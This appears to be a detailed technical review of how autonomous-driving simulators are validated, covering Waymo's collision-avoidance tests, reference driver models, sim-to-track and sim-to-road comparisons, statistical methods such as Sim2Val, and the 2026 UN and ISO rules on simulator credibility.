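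The responder results are more informative. The software avoided 32 crashes, and in 20 of them it never braked harder than 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) or steered sharply. In an example from Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), it approaches a green light, predicts that a speeding car on the cross street will not stop, and slows down until that car has passed. The software made four other crashes less severe, and in all four another vehicle turned left across the Waymo car's path. In the most improved of these, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph, which cut the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In the three unchanged crashes, another car hit the Waymo car from behind.

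### What follows if the other driver cannot react

The other vehicle took no evasive action in the simulation, even if the real driver had braked or swerved. Scanlon and colleagues call this generally conservative, because real drivers often react before an impact. Some of the simulated collisions may therefore be false alarms, as in log replay.

However, a simulated driver who cannot react can also make the test easier. If an oncoming car drifts across the centre line, the Waymo car might escape by steering into the lane that the other car is leaving. In the simulation, the other car keeps drifting and the two miss each other. A real driver might look up, steer back into that lane and hit the Waymo car, so passing the simulated test would give false confidence. The Chandler set contained only two head-on crashes with Waymo as the responder, so this probably had little effect on the total,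 but it would matter more on rural roads.

The simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic, because police reports rarely describe it. They usually had no car behind that might hit a braking Waymo car, and no van in the next lane to block its view. The figure of 82% could be too low because the other simulated driver never helps avoid the crash, or too high because the simulated road is emptier than the real one was. Scanlon and colleagues add that some of the avoided intersection crashes were near misses, so small changes in timing could have changed the result.

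### Comparing the software with an attentive driver

Every responder in the Chandler records had failed to avoid a fatal crash, so almost any competent replacement would have done better. Waymo therefore also uses a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard. The model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and its response time follows a straight line fitted to recordings of human drivers:

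response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to develop. If the intercept were 0.5 s and the slope 0.75, the model would respond after 0.8 s to a pedestrian who takes 0.4 s to step out, and after 2 s to a car that takes 2 s to drift over a line. The tester then simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best outcome. A person would have to choose without knowing which would work, so NIEON is a demanding standard in this respect.

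In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared Waymo's software with NIEON in 16 conflicts from Chandler. These are probably the 12 crashes that the software had avoided by an urgent manoeuvre and the four that it had made less severe, since the numbers match. The software prevented 12 crashes and NIEON prevented 10, so an attentive person would probably have prevented most of them too, and the difference of two could easily be chance. The difference in injury risk is larger. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%, so the risk that remained with the software was less than half of what remained with NIEON.

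### Waymo's library of 13,000 conflicts

The crashes from Chandler are too few to test every new release, so Waymo uses a much larger set of conflicts started by other road users. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes this set. The scenarios come from crash databases, studies that filmed ordinary drivers, Waymo's own driving data and a systematic list of the ways road users can cross one another's paths.

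Staff act out many of the encounters on a closed track, at safe distances or with dummies, while a Waymo vehicle records them. Engineers can then change the other road users' positions or speeds in the simulation to make an encounter more dangerous. For situations that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, they create the sensor data artificially. When Waymo prepared to expand to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its recordings contained eight to nine times as many pedestrians as those from Chandler. The team added scenarios for these areas, including one in which a person jumps from the back of a delivery truck into the road.

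Kusano and colleagues concentrate on conflicts of intermediate difficulty, because a scenario in which NIEON always or never avoids a collision does not separate good driving from bad. To check their choice of scenarios, they vary NIEON's reaction time and test whether its failure rate changes by more than chance would explain.

To pass, the software must do at least as well as NIEON at avoiding collisions, and at avoiding collisions with a substantial risk of serious injury. It must do so in each of 35 groups of related scenarios, such as vehicles cutting across its path, and again for all vehicles together and for all pedestrians and cyclists together. This prevents good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists. The version of NIEON used in the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios reacts faster, which makes that part of the test stricter.

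The evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist, and the software met the standard on both counts. Kusano and colleagues did not publish how many collisions occurred, so readers cannot tell by how much it passed. They also did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur in traffic. The test can rank the software against a model driver, but they state that it is not meant to estimate a crash rate.

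That ranking leaves out the risk that braking or swerving to avoid one road user causes a crash with someone who was not part of the original conflict. Kusano and colleagues exclude this risk because they would have to predict how those other people behave. Realistic reactive traffic would help with that prediction.

Collision counts can also be hard to interpret. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, whereas the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and left it unchanged because the software still met the standard. That may have been the right decision, but the result depends heavily on when each car reaches the pedestrian's path. A real pedestrian might also stop or step back on seeing the car brake.

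### ReD, a more complete virtual driver

NIEON mainly models when a person reacts. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced ReD (Reference Driver), which also models what the person expects and which manoeuvre they choose. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, explain the method in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, which *Nature Communications* published in 2026.

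The virtual driver does not receive the exact speeds of other vehicles. It judges them from how large a vehicle looks and how fast its image grows. For a vehicle of width w at distance d that is getting closer at speed v, the image grows at a rate of about

w × v / d²

A car's image grows a quarter as fast at twice the distance if the closing speed is the same. The model cannot detect growth below a certain threshold, so it may take longer to detect that a distant car has braked.

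The model then predicts several paths the other vehicle might take. At first it treats lawful paths, such as staying in lane, as more likely, but it stops doing so if the vehicle starts to break the rules. At each step, it adds up how badly its current plan fits the situation, which the researchers call surprise. When the total reaches a threshold, the model compares a limited number of new plans and weighs the danger of a collision against hard braking, leaving the lane and losing speed.

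In one simulation, the model was following 1.5 s behind another car at 15 m/s when that car braked hard. The model took 0.6 s to perceive the braking, another 0.6 s to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 s to move its foot, so it began braking 1.4 s after the other car did.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that enters the driver's lane. They then tested it without further adjustment at an intersection where another driver fails to give way. For the oncoming car, they had 21 or 22 human drives in a driving simulator for each of three angles. At the middle angle, where the car headed straight for the driver, most participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. But when the other car only partly entered the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people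 did.

ReD's resemblance to human drivers makes it useful for predicting what a person would do, but less obviously suitable as a pass mark. Software that crashed in 80% of the middle-angle encounters would still outperform the model. The model's crash rate in those encounters fell to 51.6% when the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans, so developers can make the standard much stricter or more lenient by changing one setting. The model also assumes that the other vehicle will not respond to what the driver does, which is a strange assumption when two people are trying to avoid each other.

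### The collision with a child in Santa Monica

Waymo had already used a model driver to defend its software in public. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The child had come out from behind a tall SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the car's speed as about 17 mph before it braked and under 6 mph at contact. Waymo told regulators that the child had minor injuries.

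According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Waymo added that its peer-reviewed model showed a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo does not name the model in the quoted statement, but the description fits NIEON.

Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) objected that the comparison was "not that simple". One reason for doubt is that a careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared. NHTSA, which opened an investigation, noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo compared the two drivers "in this same situation", which suggests that the model also started at 17 mph.

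A rough calculation suggests that the software's whole advantage could come from reacting 0.3 s sooner. Suppose both the car and the model driver brake at 7 m/s². Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 m, and slowing to 14 mph takes 1.3 m. At 17 mph (7.6 m/s), a car covers the 2.3 m difference in 0.3 s.

If the model driver took 1 s to react, the child must have appeared about 7.6 + 1.3 = 8.9 m ahead. At 12 mph, the same driver would cover 5.4 m before braking and stop after another 2 m or so, without reaching the child. Waymo's comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that the software reacted quickly, but it does not show that 17 mph was a suitable speed outside a school. ReD might help answer that question, because Waymo says it also models drivers who anticipate a risk and avoid the conflict altogether.

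### The record on the road

On public roads, Waymo has measured 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, based on more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo also publishes figures for more severe crashes. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Dividing the number of crashes avoided by the percentage reduction gives the approximate totals behind these figures:

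| Outcome | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,026 | about 185 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than people would have had on these roads. The road figure and the Chandler figure are both 82%, but they measure different things, so the road data does not confirm the Chandler result. The Chandler figure is the share of 39 fatal conflicts that the software avoided as the responder. The road figure compares crash rates, so it also depends on how often the cars get into conflicts.

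The simulation and road results agree to some extent on the type of crash avoided. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 56.7 million Waymo miles, in which the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Most of the crashes that the software avoided in the Chandler simulations were also at intersections. But intersection crashes made up most of the Chandler sample, and Scanlon and colleagues had not predicted how much each type of crash would decline on the road.

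No published study appears to compare Waymo's simulated predictions with later results on the road. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) comes close. It lists real collisions alongside those that a simulation predicted would have happened if the human operator had not taken over. Those predictions cannot be checked against the road, because the operator did take over. For a proper comparison, Waymo would have to state in advance how many crashes of each type it expected from a release per million miles, then publish the actual numbers. The collision avoidance tests do not produce such a forecast.

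The good road record cannot replace this comparison, because two companies with equally safe software could have the same crash rate even if only one had an accurate simulator. The other company's simulator might pass everything, while its track tests, human test drivers and cautious choice of routes catch the same faults before the cars carry passengers.

The record also covers only the software Waymo chose to deploy. If Waymo rejects a good release because of a false alarm in simulation, that release never reaches the road, so the record won't show the error. If a release passes simulation with a fault that causes one crash in 100 million miles, Waymo may replace the software before the fault causes a crash.

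### The freeway incidents of 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a freeway in the city, as the Associated Press recounts in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions, and it temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other areas.

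After similar incidents in May, Waymo had paused freeway trips in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction zones. The November incidents occurred despite those corrections, according to the department's statement in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To return to the freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

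These incidents put workers at risk, but nobody was hurt, so they don't count as injury crashes and are compatible with the low injury rate. The benchmarks may also leave out freeways. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page compared its cars with human crash rates on surface streets only.

The tests may have lacked the right scenario, and the public evidence does not show that the simulated traffic was unrealistic. In 2022, Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a human operator had taken over from the software and another road user had started the conflict. Their scenario library did not cover 106 of these, or 25%, and in 46 of the 106 a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. They added new scenarios to fill these gaps, which more human-like drivers in the existing scenarios would not have filled.

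A test can also contain the right scenario but measure the wrong thing. The collision avoidance tests count collisions and likely injuries. A car that drove into a closed lane and stopped without hitting anything would cause neither, so it would pass. Waymo uses other tests, including simulations based on past driving, but it has not published enough about them to show whether any would have caught the mistake.

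Simulated sensors are another possible cause, for instance if the simulated cones and signs were easier to recognise than those on Route 101. Unrealistic traffic is a more plausible explanation for the highway patrol incident. Officers hold back traffic by driving slowly in front of it, and other drivers understand that they should stay behind. A traffic model trained on recordings without such manoeuvres would be unlikely to produce one, so missing scenarios and unrealistic traffic are hard to separate here.

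Waymo could investigate the cause by rebuilding each incident in its simulator and running the software that was in the cars that day. If the simulated car also enters the closure, the simulator was good enough to expose the fault, and the problem lay in the choice of scenarios, the measure of success or the company's response to the result. If the simulated car turns away, the simulation differs from the road in a way that changes the car's behavior. Engineers could then replace the simulated sensor data and traffic movements with the recorded ones to find out which caused the change.

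## Simulated tests repeated on tracks and roads

Waymo has not published a comparison of its simulated predictions with later results on the road, but other teams have run the same tests in simulation and with real vehicles. The two sets of results can agree on *verdicts* (the vehicle fails the same scenarios in both), *rankings* (the same vehicle does better in both) or *rates* (the vehicle fails equally often in both). One kind of agreement does not guarantee the others. For example, a car could fail 10 of 100 scenarios in simulation and 10 different ones on a track. The rates would match even though every simulated failure was a false alarm.

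### A hesitating pedestrian in simulation and on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) was an early direct comparison of verdicts from simulated and track tests. The researchers built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. In their scenario, a car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

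The scenario was written in Scenic, a programming language that lets a tester specify a range of values instead of a single one. The pedestrian set off 7 to 15 s after the car, walked 4 to 7 m at 1 m/s and then hesitated for 1 to 3 s. To pass the test, the car had to keep its centre more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian's throughout. A program called VerifAI picked values from these ranges at random, ran the simulation and recorded how close the car came to breaking this rule. The car broke it in 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests.

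The researchers then repeated seven cases on the track with a Lincoln MKZ and a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform. F1 and F2 had failed in simulation. M1, M2 and M3 had passed, but with timings close to those of failed tests. S1 and S2 had passed, and so had the tests with similar timings.

| Case | Result in simulation | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
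|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| F1 | Unsafe | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | Unsafe | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | Safe, near failures | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | Safe, near failures | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | Safe, near failures | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | Safe | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | Safe | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

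The car was unsafe in five of the eight track runs that repeated simulated failures (62.5%), and it hit the dummy in one of those five. It was safe in 14 of the 15 runs that repeated simulated passes (93.3%). The three safe runs of simulated failures count as false alarms, and the one unsafe run of a simulated pass, M3, counts as false confidence.

This is good evidence that the simulation found dangerous timings. If the simulated results had been unrelated to the track results, the chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs coming from F1 and F2 would have been only about 1%. But that calculation treats the 23 runs as independent, when they came from only seven cases of a single scenario.

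The distance by which a test passed in simulation was a poor predictor of its safety on the track. M3 had more room in simulation than S1 did, but it was the only simulated pass that became unsafe on the track. Failures at slightly different timings were a better warning. Testers who want to rely on a simulated pass should therefore repeat the simulation with small changes in timing.

### Why the track runs differed from the simulation

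Some of the differences came from the track equipment. The platform could not start the dummy automatically, so when the car moved off, someone started a countdown and then released the dummy by hand. This may help explain why the smallest distance in M2 ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 m. Rong and colleagues point out that in scripted scenarios generally, a fixed delay can also prevent the intended encounter.

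Fremont and colleagues list several other possible causes. GPS errors could shift the car's starting position, the simulated lidar returned fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in the two tests. The model of the car's movement was also imperfect.

To separate errors in the simulator from errors in timing, the researchers took four track runs with accurate position records, worked out when the dummy had actually moved, and simulated each run five times with those timings. At the worst point, the car's simulated and real paths differed by about 5 to 11 on a scale that counts a metre or a second as 1, while the five simulations of the same run differed by only about 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not correctly model a slight uphill slope. The researchers concluded that the simulation could reproduce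 similar behaviour but was not accurate enough to guarantee how the real car would behave.

The track runs exposed faults in Apollo. In four of the six unsafe runs, it kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The researchers diagnosed these faults from the track data, so agreement between the simulated and track results does not prove that the simulated failures had the same causes.

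The comparison also leaves out human reactions. When the car crept forward, a real pedestrian might have stepped back or hurried across, but the dummy, like the simulated pedestrian, followed its programmed movement. The agreement therefore supports the models of the car and its sensors, but doesn't test a model of human behaviour. The Michigan group's tests of a real car among virtual traffic have the same limitation.

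### Why matching verdicts may still give the wrong rate

The figures of 62.5% and 93.3% are hard to turn into a failure rate. Of the 1,294 simulated tests, about 26 failed and 1,268 passed. If 62.5% of those failures and 6.7% of those passes were unsafe on the track, the real numbers would be about 16 and 85:

(16 + 85) / 1,294 ≈ 7.8%

That is almost four times the simulated rate of 2%, and more than four in five of the unsafe cases would be among the simulated passes. The estimate is probably too high, because 10 of the 15 track runs of simulated passes came from cases close to failures, and most of the 1,268 passes are probably not that close. But it shows why false confidence matters so much when failures are rare, since even a small share of the many passes can include more unsafe cases than all the simulated failures.

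Even a correct figure would not be the failure rate on real streets, because VerifAI sampled every delay in the range with equal probability, and real pedestrians' delays are not all equally likely.

### Sharpening a road estimate with simulation

A simulator with inaccurate rates can still make road tests more informative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a statistical technique called *control variates* for this purpose. A developer simulates every event that the vehicle has met on the road, which gives n pairs of road and simulated results. The developer also simulates k more events of the same kind without driving them. The estimate is

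road average + β × (average of the k extra simulations − average of the n paired simulations)

The best value for the weight β is k / (n + k) multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts road results from simulated ones.

Suppose the nearest vehicle was 10 m away on average in 500 road events. In simulations of the same events the average is 12 m, and in 5,000 extra simulations it is 11.5 m. If β is 0.8, the estimate is

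10 + 0.8 × (11.5 − 12) = 9.6 m

The simulated distances are 2 m too long, but this error is in both simulated averages, so it cancels out. An error of 5 m would give the same estimate. The difference of 0.5 m suggests that the vehicle happened to have slightly more room than usual in the 500 road events, and the method corrects for that.

The errors cancel only if the pairs and the extra simulations represent the same driving. Suppose the simulator exaggerates distances by 2 m during the day and 5 m at night. If all the pairs come from daytime driving but the extra simulations include night driving, the pairs reveal only the 2 m error, and 3 m of the error at night remains uncorrected. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often violate this condition by collecting data mainly from interesting or dangerous situations.

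The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ between simulated and road results. With the best weight, the variance of the road-only estimate is multiplied by

1 − ρ² × k / (n + k)

For n = 500, k = 5,000 and ρ² = 0.5, the factor is 1 − 0.5 × 5,000 / 5,500 ≈ 0.545, so the estimate is as precise as one from about 917 road events (500 / 0.545).

An equivalent way of writing the variance makes the reason clearer. It is proportional to

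(1 − ρ²) / n + ρ² / (n + k)

The simulation predicts a share ρ² of the variation between events. The method averages this share over all 5,500 events, but the rest over only the 500 road events. In this example, even unlimited simulation would therefore improve the estimate no more than another 500 road events would. The formula also helps a developer divide a budget between road and simulated events. If a road event costs 100 times as much as a simulated one and ρ² is 0.5, the best mix is about nine extra simulations for each road event.

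Control variates reduce the road driving needed, whereas the Michigan group's importance sampling reduces the simulated driving. For rare crashes, the reduction in road driving is likely to be small. If none of the road events includes a crash, all the road results are zero, so β is zero and the simulations don't improve the estimate. If crashes do occur, and the simulator reproduces half of them and produces as many false ones as it misses, the correlation is about 0.5 and ρ² about 0.25, so unlimited simulation would reduce the road mileage by at most a quarter. Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles for measuring the US death rate to within 20% would become 6.6 billion.

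### What the Sim2Val experiments compared

Some results in *Sim2Val* compare two kinds of simulation and involve no road tests. In nuPlan, Luo and colleagues used a simulation in which the other vehicles followed fixed paths to improve estimates for one with reactive traffic, which takes more compute. With 565 paired runs and 1,320 extra fixed-path simulations of intersections, they reduced the variance of the estimates by up to 22%. The reduction rose to 35% when a neural network first learned to predict the reactive result from the fixed-path result and features of the scene. In scenarios near long vehicles, the two methods reduced the number of pairs needed for one measure by 51% and 58%.

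These figures show how much the behaviour of the traffic affects test results, although they don't measure agreement with reality. At intersections, the correlation between the two simulations was only about 0.43 for whether the time to collision fell below one second, so the simulation with fixed paths accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other simulation's result.

The researchers compared simulation with real driving using road tests of one end-to-end driving system, which plans its driving directly from sensor data. They rebuilt 138 events at intersections and 75 on curved roads in a neural simulator, which learns how a scene looks from recordings and can generate camera images from new positions. Each simulation replayed 2 s of the recorded drive, and then the driving system took control for 8 s. The distances below are probably in metres.

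| Events | Measure | Extra simulations | Road average | Combined estimate | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Intersections | Distance to nearest vehicle | 781 | 10.56 | 9.59 | 82.9% |
| Curved roads | Distance to nearest vehicle | 423 | 10.77 | 11.94 | 69.5% |
| Intersections | Distance from lane centre | 781 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 81.7% |
| Curved roads | Distance from lane centre | 423 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 74.3% |

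For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, the simulations made 138 road events as informative as 807. This 82.9% reduction in variance is close to the maximum of 85%, which a perfect correlation would have given with that number of simulations. The paper's printed variances for the last row imply a reduction of 92%, more than the formula allows, so one of them is probably a misprint.

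The correlation between simulation and road was above 0.9 for both measures. This is strong evidence that the simulator can improve estimates of these averages in similar driving, but much weaker evidence that it predicts responses to unfamiliar behaviour. Differences between scenes can produce a high correlation even if the simulated driving is mediocre. For example, the nearest vehicle might be 3 m away in heavy traffic and 40 m away on a nearly empty road, in both the simulation and the recording.

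NVIDIA, where most of the research team works, says the simulations were run in AlpaSim, its open-source neural simulator. According to NVIDIA's guide, AlpaSim replays the moving objects from the original scene, and learned traffic models such as CATK will be added later. The other vehicles in the road comparison therefore probably repeated their recorded movements. If so, those movements were real responses to the same driving system that the researchers then simulated, which would help the simulated results agree with the road results.

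Luo and colleagues suggest also taking the extra scenes from recordings of human drivers or other driving systems. The replayed vehicles in those scenes responded to somebody else's driving, so they may come too close to the system being tested. The simulator's error in the extra scenes would then differ from its error in the pairs, and the two would no longer cancel out.

The method reduces the variance only slightly when simulated and real results are weakly correlated. In an experiment with a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in speed was 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by about 0.3%.

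### Truck drives repeated in Waabi World

Urtasun, who leads the self-driving truck company Waabi, argues in *Simulator realism* (2025) that developers should compare individual simulated and real drives as well as averages. A simulated truck might brake hard as often as a real one, but for a different reason. For example, the simulated truck might wrongly detect pedestrians in crowded scenes, while the real one reacts to pieces of tyre on a motorway. The braking rates would match even though the simulation had missed the real truck's fault.

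Waabi therefore rebuilds real drives in its simulator, Waabi World, and lets the same version of the software drive them again. The other road users react to the simulated truck. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the simulator also reproduces delays in the truck's onboard computer, which could reduce one of the mismatches that Fremont and colleagues suspected. Waabi then compares the truck's two paths:

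realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

The average score was 99.7%. Five published examples, all of them lane changes or merges, scored between 99.0% and 99.8%.

These results suggest that the simulated truck closely follows the real one in ordinary driving. Urtasun calls the average score "irrefutable evidence" of a faithful simulation, but that claim is too strong without the number of drives or the share that included a dangerous event. The simulated and real tests can also have different outcomes despite a high score. If the distance is relative to the length of the drive, a score of 99.7% over 500 m means that the paths were 1.5 m apart on average. That hardly matters on an empty road, but it could mean that one truck hits a stopped car and the other misses it.

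### Whether simulated rankings hold in reality

None of the nuPlan planner rankings were checked on the road, and neither were the published comparisons for neural simulators. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a test of four driving systems in 501 scenes. The systems kept the same order for total collisions and departures from the road when one neural simulator replaced another inside AlpaSim. The paper treats the older simulator, which reconstructs each scene from recordings, as a strong reference for real behaviour. But the four systems did not drive those scenes on the road, and because both simulators ran inside AlpaSim, any error in its software could affect both rankings equally.

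A public AlpaSim challenge now ranks driving systems on thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries. The score penalises collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress, according to KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), written by one of the organisers. *Lao Siji* (2026), which presents one of the entries, reports that in the part of the challenge that uses NVIDIA's own recordings, the other road users replay their recorded movements. A system that drives differently from the recorded car may therefore lose points for collisions that real drivers would have avoided. The organisers could check the ranking by running several entries in a real car on the same routes. KE:SAI has a research vehicle for real-world testing, but does not appear to have published such a comparison.

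*DREAM* (2026) applies this kind of check to robot arms, comparing three control systems on two tasks, both in a reconstructed simulation and on a real robot. In both tasks, the systems ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real robot. Random rankings would match in both tasks only once in 36 attempts, so this is fairly good evidence for such a small experiment. The simulated success rates were less accurate. They were 7 to 14 percentage points too low in five of the six comparisons and matched the real rate in the sixth.

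Errors of this size can reverse a close ranking. Suppose A succeeds in 80% of real attempts and B in 75%. If the simulation underestimates A by 14 percentage points and B by 7, their simulated success rates are 66% and 68%, and B ranks above A.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tests whether errors on recorded data predict how well a system drives, both in the CARLA simulator and on a small remote-controlled car. Giving more weight to errors made when the driving model was uncertain improved the correlation with driving performance by more than 13% in CARLA, and by more than that on the car. The physical test makes the result more convincing, but a small car is a poor substitute for a full-size vehicle in traffic.

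### How few studies check a safety verdict

In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 peer-reviewed studies of the reality gap. Of these, 132 made a direct or matched comparison with reality, but only 34 reported a safety outcome, such as collisions, near misses or failed tests. Only 18 did both, including the track experiment by Fremont and colleagues. SimNet is also among the 18, but it compared simulated paths with recorded ones and counted collisions only in simulation. Fewer than 18 of the studies therefore compared a simulated safety outcome with a physical one.

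Researchers compared sensor data or perception in 107 studies, driving behaviour in 96 and vehicle dynamics in 37. Only three studies covered all of these and safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that even comparing all four does not show that a particular discrepancy changed a test verdict. A more lifelike camera image may make no difference to how the car drives, while a small delay may cause a collision if the car is already braking at the last moment. The review leaves out unpublished industrial work, so companies may have better evidence than the published research.

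To find out which simulation errors matter, researchers could change one part of a simulation at a time, such as other drivers' reaction time, and count how many pass or fail results change. They would also need matching physical tests to learn which results were right. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired simulated and physical runs that report every combination of pass and fail and separate borderline cases from routine ones.

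Checking simulated passes on a track is practical for a single scenario. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of simulated passes would fail on the track, a team would need to repeat about 300 randomly chosen passes there without a failure. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for a day to set up their equipment and complete about 25 runs. At that pace, 300 runs would take 12 days.

Testing whether the simulated drivers react realistically is harder, because a dummy on a track does not react as a person would and nobody can repeat an encounter on a public road. Researchers can compare simulated and real reactions only across many similar encounters, so they may miss errors that cancel out in the average.

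## What UN Regulation No. 185 and ISO/PAS 34506 require of a simulator

Few published studies have checked simulated safety verdicts against physical tests, yet regulators now expect manufacturers to include simulation in their evidence. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Both require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. In October, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for assessing simulators.

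### Legal force and where the rules apply

The two UN rules have much the same technical content but belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. There, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it, and members recognise one another's approvals. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN regulation binds the members that apply it.

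Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the members on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. It will not bind members that object or give notice that they won't apply it yet.

GTR No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template for national rules and has no force of its own. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member should start the process of adopting all or part of a GTR into its national rules, or explain in writing why it cannot. The session reports in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) show that China told the UN working group its regulation would follow the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated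 driving in May 2026. NHTSA has since begun to update its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027, according to working papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules.

An earlier EU regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), has similar requirements. It sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles and includes an assessment of the simulation tools a manufacturer uses. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper on simulation methods, describes the regulation's rules as covering the team's experience, proof and traceable documentation. It calls them a useful baseline, but general, qualitative and aimed more at certification than at scientific rigour.

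### How the rules combine simulation, track and road tests

Both UN rules apply to systems that do all of the driving within the conditions they were designed for, such as motorways in dry weather. The manufacturer must submit a *safety case*, a set of claims about the vehicle's safety with arguments and evidence for each. The main claim is that the system drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver".

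The evidence has to come from simulation, track tests and road tests, each of which makes up for a weakness in the others. A simulator can run thousands of variations of one encounter, a track test shows whether the physical car behaves as it did in the simulator, and a road test exposes the car to unscripted traffic. The authority then examines the safety case and can run its own *confirmatory tests*. After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor it and report serious events.

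Neither document contains a standard set of simulated scenarios that every vehicle must pass. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks. The manufacturer therefore chooses most of the tests and has to justify the choice.

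### What a manufacturer has to show about its simulator

A *credibility assessment* is a judgement of whether a simulator's results are reliable enough for a particular use. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft GTR required manufacturers to describe their simulation tools and state each tool's scope, assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty. They also had to estimate numerical errors, review the results of validation tests and explain any difference between simulated and real results. The draft set no minimum accuracy, but it required the quality of the simulation to be in proportion to the risk.

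London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and would benefit if simulation became compulsory, but a critic of the draft confirms much of this summary. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, complained that the draft's rules on simulation credibility were "extremely prescriptive" and even covered the qualifications of individual staff. It also objected that the draft gave no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer could not know when it had done enough.

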